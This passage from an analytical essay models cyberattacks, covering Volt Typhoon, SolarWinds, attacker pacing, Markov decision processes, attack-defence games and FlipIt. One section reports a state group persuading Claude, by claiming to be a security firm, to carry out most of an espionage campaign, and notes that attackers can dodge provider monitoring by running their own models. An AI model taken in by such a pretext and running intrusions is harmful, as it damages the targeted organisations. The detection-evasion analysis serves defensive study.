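After that, the group does very little. In one network it probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years, and in another it copied the database twice in nine months. One of CISA's industry partners saw it collect passwords at regular intervals. Exponential waits are irregular; with an average of 90 days, 28% would be shorter than 30 days and 26% longer than 120.

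The steps aren't independent either, because a single copy of the database can provide the passwords for many later steps. The rates also aren't stationary, since the group is busy until it has working accounts and then nearly silent. In some cases it may also have used stolen accounts only during normal working hours, to avoid setting off alarms. Its activity would then depend partly on what it thought the defenders were watching.

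Speed matters least of all to the group, because it wants to be in the network on the day a crisis begins, and nobody knows that date. A time-to-compromise curve is of little use for such an attack. The chance that the access still works on a given day is more useful. If defenders found intruders at a constant rate of 0.001 per day, 16% of intrusions would last at least five years. CISA's cases aren't enough to confirm or refute that rate, because nobody knows how many similar intrusions ended sooner or are still going on.

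### An update that opened many doors

The US government attributes the attack on the software company SolarWinds to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers got into the company's network in September 2019 and spent the autumn testing whether they could alter its software unnoticed. They inserted a working backdoor in February 2020, and customers began to receive it in an update the next month. The attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems.

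The backdoor waited for up to two weeks on a customer's machine before contacting the attackers. A timed automaton with a minimum waiting time represents this deliberate delay better than an exponential distribution, under which the first contact is most likely to come immediately.

As many as 18,000 customers installed the update, but the attackers exploited only a small fraction of them. An attack tree with a separate branch for each customer would have to allow for one act opening thousands of branches at once. A developer whose partners hold copies of its model weights faces the same problem if two of those partners share a supplier.

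The attackers' rates changed as they moved from testing to waiting to spying. An analyst could represent this with a chain of phases, each with its own rates. The attackers' decision in June is harder to represent. They gave up the chance of new victims to make discovery less likely, which an attacker who cared only about speed would not have done.

### When AI does most of the work

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and that turned out to be an espionage campaign. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the case in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. A Chinese state-sponsored group told Anthropic's model Claude that it was a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.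 The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

These 30 attacks all relied on Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could interfere with all of them after noticing any one. If each attack gave Anthropic an independent 2% chance of noticing something wrong, it would have a 45% chance of noticing at least one of the 30. A tree for one victim would leave out the chance that Anthropic detects the attacker through the other 29.

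Attackers can avoid a provider's monitoring by running a model themselves. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports an Israeli firm's account of an AI-run attack on Taiwan's government by hackers who may have links to China. The attackers' tool, built from open-source software, kept generating new strategies during the attack. A measured success rate may therefore be out of date a day later if the tool has changed its approach.

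Attackers don't have to run AI tools at full speed, although AI has so far been associated mostly with speed. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) describes state-backed hackers who use AI to work faster and on a larger scale. That speed can make attacks easier to detect. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google found that one group's automated tools left noisy traces, though it did not say that the group worked for a state. AI could also make slow attacks cheaper, because attackers wouldn't have to pay people to wait for months.

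### Is an opponent a random process?

Campaigns like these strengthen an older doubt about the whole approach. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, reviewed attempts to measure security between 1981 and 2008, a period that includes both the privilege graph and the intrusion-tolerant server. Verendel classified the methods by what they measured, what they assumed and how researchers had validated them, and found that the validity of most was "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from fields such as economics and reliability theory without showing that the results held for systems in use.

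This argument is about missing evidence, so better evidence could answer it. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, raised a different objection in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* in January 2010. He thought the hypothesis that numbers can correctly represent "security" was too broad to test. He argued that nobody would claim a number can correctly represent health, yet doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. He added that plenty of useful things are not correct. Both points support narrower uses of the models, such as ranking two defences, but a model is useful for this only if its errors don't change the ranking.

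The deeper objection is that attackers react to defences, which a random process does not do. Storms don't change course when a city builds a sea wall, so an engineer can use old storm records to design a new wall. But suppose intruders log in at night 40% of the time, and a company installs an alarm for night-time logins. If the intruders find out, they will log in during the day and the alarm will catch nobody. The 40% figure was accurate until the company acted on it and the intruders adapted.

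One reply is that a random time can describe the defenders' ignorance without implying that the attacker behaves randomly. Suppose an attacker has already chosen one of the next 100 days for an attack. Defenders who know nothing about the plan can reasonably give each day a 1% chance. If they inspect on one day picked at random, they have a 1% chance of picking the day of the attack.

This reply works only if the attacker's choice doesn't depend on what the defenders do. If the company announces the date of its inspection, the attacker will pick another day, and the chance of a match falls from 1% to zero. An analyst can account for such reactions by leaving the attacker's choice open and having a model checker compute the worst case. The result then holds for any attacker who uses only the options the analyst thought to include, even one who knows the defenders' plans.

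### The best pace for an attack

A small model shows what happens when the attacker can choose how fast to work. Let *x* be the attacker's pace, with 1 as the normal pace. The attacker reaches the goal at rate λx, so working twice as fast halves the average time needed. The defenders detect and stop the attack at rate

μ₀ + μx².

The first part, μ₀, is background detection, which doesn't depend on what the attacker does. The second part grows with the square of the pace, so working twice as fast makes this kind of detection four times as likely per day. The attacker's chance of winning the race is

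P(x) = λx / (λx + μ₀ + μx²) = λ / (λ + μ₀/x + μx).

The attacker therefore wants to make μ₀/x + μx as small as possible. The first term is the risk from taking too long, and the second is the risk from making too much noise. The derivative of their sum is μ − μ₀/x², which is zero at

x = √(μ₀/μ).

At that pace the two terms are equal, and the chance of success is

P = λ / (λ + 2√(μ₀μ)).

Suppose λ and μ are both 0.1 per day and μ₀ is 0.001 per day. The best pace is then a tenth of the normal one:

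| Pace | Progress rate per day | Detection rate per day | Chance of success | Average length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.401 | 33% | 1.7 days |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.101 | 50% | 5 days |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 66% | 13 days |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 83% | 83 days |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00101 | 50% | 498 days |

Slowing down from the normal pace to the best one raises the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 83%. Slowing down by another factor of ten eliminates the whole gain, because background detection has much more time to catch the attacker.

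Slowing down helps the attacker even more when an attack has several stages. If the attacker must complete four such stages in a row, the chance of success is 6% at the normal pace and 48% at the best pace. A successful attack takes 20 days on average at the normal pace and 333 days at the best pace. An analyst who timed attackers only at their normal pace would underestimate the chance of success by a factor of eight.

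All this depends on detection rising faster than progress as the attacker speeds up. If the detection rate were μ₀ + μx, doubling the pace would double both the progress and the detection rate due to the attacker's activity. Slowing down would only give background detection more time, so the best strategy would be to go as fast as possible. The target determines which of the two formulas is more accurate. An alarm that counts failed logins per hour will miss someone who makes one attempt a day, but a system that records every access to a sensitive file will catch ten slow readings as easily as ten fast ones.

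Volt Typhoon's long silences are weak evidence for the squared term. The group had reason to stay quiet under either formula, since it already had access and was waiting for a crisis.

### Detection that does not depend on activity

If background detection were zero, the chance of success would be λ/(λ + μx), which rises towards 100% as the pace falls towards zero. Better alarms would make no difference to an attacker with unlimited time, who could always go slowly enough to avoid them. Even a small amount of background detection limits how much an attacker can gain by slowing down.

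A company might spend its budget on making either kind of detection ten times stronger. Which one looks better depends on whether the attacker adjusts:

| Change | Attacker keeps to the normal pace | Attacker chooses the best pace | Average length at the best pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 83% | 83 days |
| Detection of activity ten times stronger | 9% | 61% | 194 days |
| Background detection ten times stronger | 48% | 61% | 19 days |

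The stronger alarms and the extra background detection are equally effective against attackers who adjust their pace, because the formula for the best chance of success contains μ₀ and μ only as a product. But if the company tests both changes by hiring attackers who work at the normal pace for a week or two, the alarms will look very effective and the background detection will look like a waste of money. Simulations with a fixed attacker profile can mislead in the same way.

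The stronger alarms also make the attacker go more slowly, which helps the company if the target is a secret that soon loses its value. Stronger background detection makes the attacker hurry, so the company learns the outcome sooner.

Defenders can provide background detection by searching for intruders even when there has been no alarm. CISA urges organisations to hunt for activity like Volt Typhoon's, but the group is hard to find because it relies on genuine accounts and tools already installed on the victim's machines. If each search had only a 10% chance of finding such an intruder, searching every 100 days would give a background rate of about 0.001 per day. Raising the rate to 0.01 would require searching every ten days, or searching every 100 days with a method that never missed. The search dates should be hard to predict so that the intruder can't prepare for them.

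A victim can also learn of an intrusion from someone else's investigation. SolarWinds learned of its intruders because FireEye was investigating its own breach. An attacker can't prevent this kind of discovery by staying quiet in the victim's network, though the victim has no control over how often it happens.

Frequent password changes instead force an intruder to be active. A group that has to steal new passwords every few weeks can't stay silent for a year. If this kept the pace in the example from falling below 0.5, the attacker's chance of success would be at most 66% instead of 83%.

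### Working backwards from a deadline

A pace of 0.1 is best only for an attacker with unlimited time. An attacker who has to finish within 30 days would usually run out of time at that pace, and would have only a 25% chance of success. The best constant pace for a 30-day deadline is about 0.5, which gives a 59% chance of success. The attacker can do better still by changing pace during the attack.

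A Markov decision process can represent such changes. It is a Markov chain in which someone chooses an action in each state, and that action determines the probabilities of the next states. The best choice follows from working backwards. Let V(s) be the attacker's highest possible chance of success from state *s*. It is 1 at the goal and 0 once the defenders have stopped the attack. In every other state it is

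V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The attacker compares the actions by the average value of the states they lead to, and takes the best.

For the attack with a deadline, the state is the time left. Let V be the chance of success with that much time left. Reaching the goal now would raise the chance from V to 1, while being caught would lower it from V to 0. The attacker should therefore choose the pace that maximises

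λx(1 − V) − (μ₀ + μx²)V.

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = λ(1 − V)/(2μV). An attacker with a good chance of success has a lot to lose and should go slowly, whereas one who is running out of time should take more risks. Starting at the deadline, where V is zero, and working back gives:

| Time left | Best pace | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.1 | 19% |
| 15 days | 0.45 | 53% |
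| 30 days | 0.29 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 83% |

An attacker with 30 days does best to start at about a third of the normal pace and work at twice the normal pace on the last day, if nothing limits the speed of the work. This raises the chance of success from 59% to 63%. Defenders who watched only the first three weeks would have a poor idea of what to expect in the fourth.

A Markov decision process assumes that whoever makes the choices can see the current state. Here, that means the attacker knows the time left and whether the defenders have already responded. This is reasonable if defenders cut off an intruder as soon as they find one, but wrong if they watch quietly for a few weeks to find out what the intruder wants. In that case, the attacker will keep acting on a value of V that is too high, and the calculation will overstate the risk.

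### Games between attackers and defenders

The defenders make no choices in that calculation. In a stochastic game, both sides choose their actions, and whether an action succeeds depends on chance. *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios* (Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker, 2016) translates attack–defence trees into such games and solves them with the model checker PRISM-games.

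Aslanyan and colleagues use sequential gates to divide their trees into phases. In each phase, the defenders choose first, and the attacker then sees which defences they are attempting but not whether these will work. The defenders see only whether earlier phases succeeded. Aslanyan and colleagues gave the attacker this advantage so that the result would be conservative.

One example is an attacker who wants to infect a computer:

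| Phase | Attacker's actions | Defenders' action |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the virus | Send an email (20%), hand out a USB stick (60%) | – |
| Keep it on the computer | – | Run an antivirus program (70%) |
| Run it | Execute the file (75%) | Restore the registry (85%) |

The percentages are each action's chance of success. If the attacker only sends an email and the defenders use both defences, the attack succeeds with probability

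0.2 × 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.7%.

Solving the game gives 2.3%, more than three times as much. The attacker's best strategy is to both send the email and hand out the USB stick, which delivers the virus 68% of the time. PRISM-games also prints the strategy, so the defenders can see where the extra risk comes from.

Seeing the defenders' moves doesn't help the attacker here. The game attaches no cost to the defences, so the defenders always use both and the attacker learns nothing by watching. Seeing their moves does help when the defenders can't use every defence at once. Suppose they have two doors and one guard, who stops anyone coming through the door he is watching. An attacker who can see the guard always gets in, while one who can't gets in only half the time if the guard picks a door at random. Under Aslanyan and colleagues' rules, the defenders could never benefit from this kind of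 unpredictability.

In a larger example, thieves break into a warehouse to remove the electronic tags from its goods. They succeed 41% of the time if both sides play their best, and 68% of the time, based on the same figures, if the defenders do nothing. These games put events in order but don't measure time, so a thief can choose what to do but not how fast to do it. An analyst could add slow and fast versions of each action, with different chances of success, but the game still wouldn't show whether the slow version finished before a deadline.

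### FlipIt

Van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest designed the game FlipIt for attacks that nobody notices at the time. Two players compete for control of something, such as an account. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, which has a fixed cost, but neither can see who has control until they move. A player's score is their share of time in control minus the cost of their moves. The game has no final goal, so it suits access that defenders can take back, like Volt Typhoon's, much better than the theft of a file.

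Suppose a company changes a password every 30 days, and stealing the new one costs the attacker the value of five days of control. An attacker who knows the schedule steals the password right after each change, so they have control almost all the time and keep 83% of the value of that control after costs.

If the company instead changes the password at random, with exponentially distributed waits that still average 30 days, the attacker can't tell when the old one has stopped working. The attacker's best plan is then to steal it again about every 22 days. This gives the attacker control 71% of the time, but the gain after costs is only 48% of what constant control would be worth. Exponential waits suit the defenders because they are memoryless, so knowing the date of the last change doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

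If the company changes the password every five days or less on average, stealing it costs the attacker at least as much as the resulting control is worth, so the attacker's best choice is to give up. A state may value access much more than the company expects, in which case the company would have to change the password much more often to deter it.

Random timing loses its advantage if the attacker can check unnoticed whether a stolen password still works, because the attacker can then steal a new one as soon as the old one fails. CISA says Volt Typhoon returned to the same organisations over several years to check and perhaps improve its access. A realistic version of the game would have to include some risk of discovery with each check.

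### Taking away the attacker's next step

Recent work in logic models defenders who can change the network during an attack. It starts from an attack graph, in which each node is a position the attacker can reach and each edge is an attack that leads from one position to another. Defenders can temporarily remove an edge by reconfiguring part of the system, for example by moving a service to another machine. Every removal has a cost because it may interrupt the service for legitimate users.

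*A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game with clocks. Whenever the attacker reaches a new position, the defenders may disable some of the edges leading out of it, up to a fixed budget. The attacker then takes one of the remaining edges, and the disabled ones become available again. An attack always succeeds unless its edge is disabled, in which case the attacker stays in the same place.

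In one example, the attacker wants full control of a server, and two of the attacks would reveal the attacker's identity. With a budget of 4 per step, the defenders can block every other route and steer the attacker towards those two, so the attacker can't gain control without being identified. With a budget of 3, the defenders can't prevent an unidentified attacker from taking control, but they can guarantee identifying the attacker within three time units of losing the server.

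Dahani, Leneutre and colleagues (2026), in *A Verification Framework for Obstruction, Probability, and Time*, add probabilities. Their example is a modern car, in which an attacker gets in through the entertainment system or a wireless connection and tries to reach the controls that move the vehicle. They ask whether defenders with a budget of 5 per step can keep the attacker's chance of reaching the controls within nine time units to at most 76%. The defenders can, and the strategy given in the paper reduces that chance to zero. It uses the full budget of 5 to disable the last edge before the controls, which every route goes through.

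That result is easy to confirm from the graph, but the printed algorithm is wrong in general. It compares the required probability with that of each step separately, when it should use the product of the probabilities along the route. If an attacker has to complete two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the chance of completing both is 81%. The algorithm would accept a claim that this chance is at least 85%, because each step's probability is above 85%.

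Neither logic captures the burden a patient attacker puts on the defenders. Their budget limits what they can disable at each step and resets when the attacker moves. Blocking an attacker who stays in one position for a year therefore uses no more of the budget than blocking one who stays for an hour, although switching off a service for a year does far more harm. Dahani and colleagues also count an attacker who meets a disabled edge as having failed for good, but a patient attacker would try again later. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of meeting a disabled edge, the chance of at least one success rises from 50% with one attempt to about 88% with three.

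Both logics also give the defenders more information than they are likely to have. The defenders always know the attacker's exact position, and the attacker sees which edges are left. In the intrusions that CISA dated back five years, the victims did not know for most of that time that anyone was in their network. Defenders who don't know where the attacker is can't wait for the attacker to reach the last position before the controls. They would have to keep the final edge disabled all the time and accept whatever effect that has on the people who need to use it.
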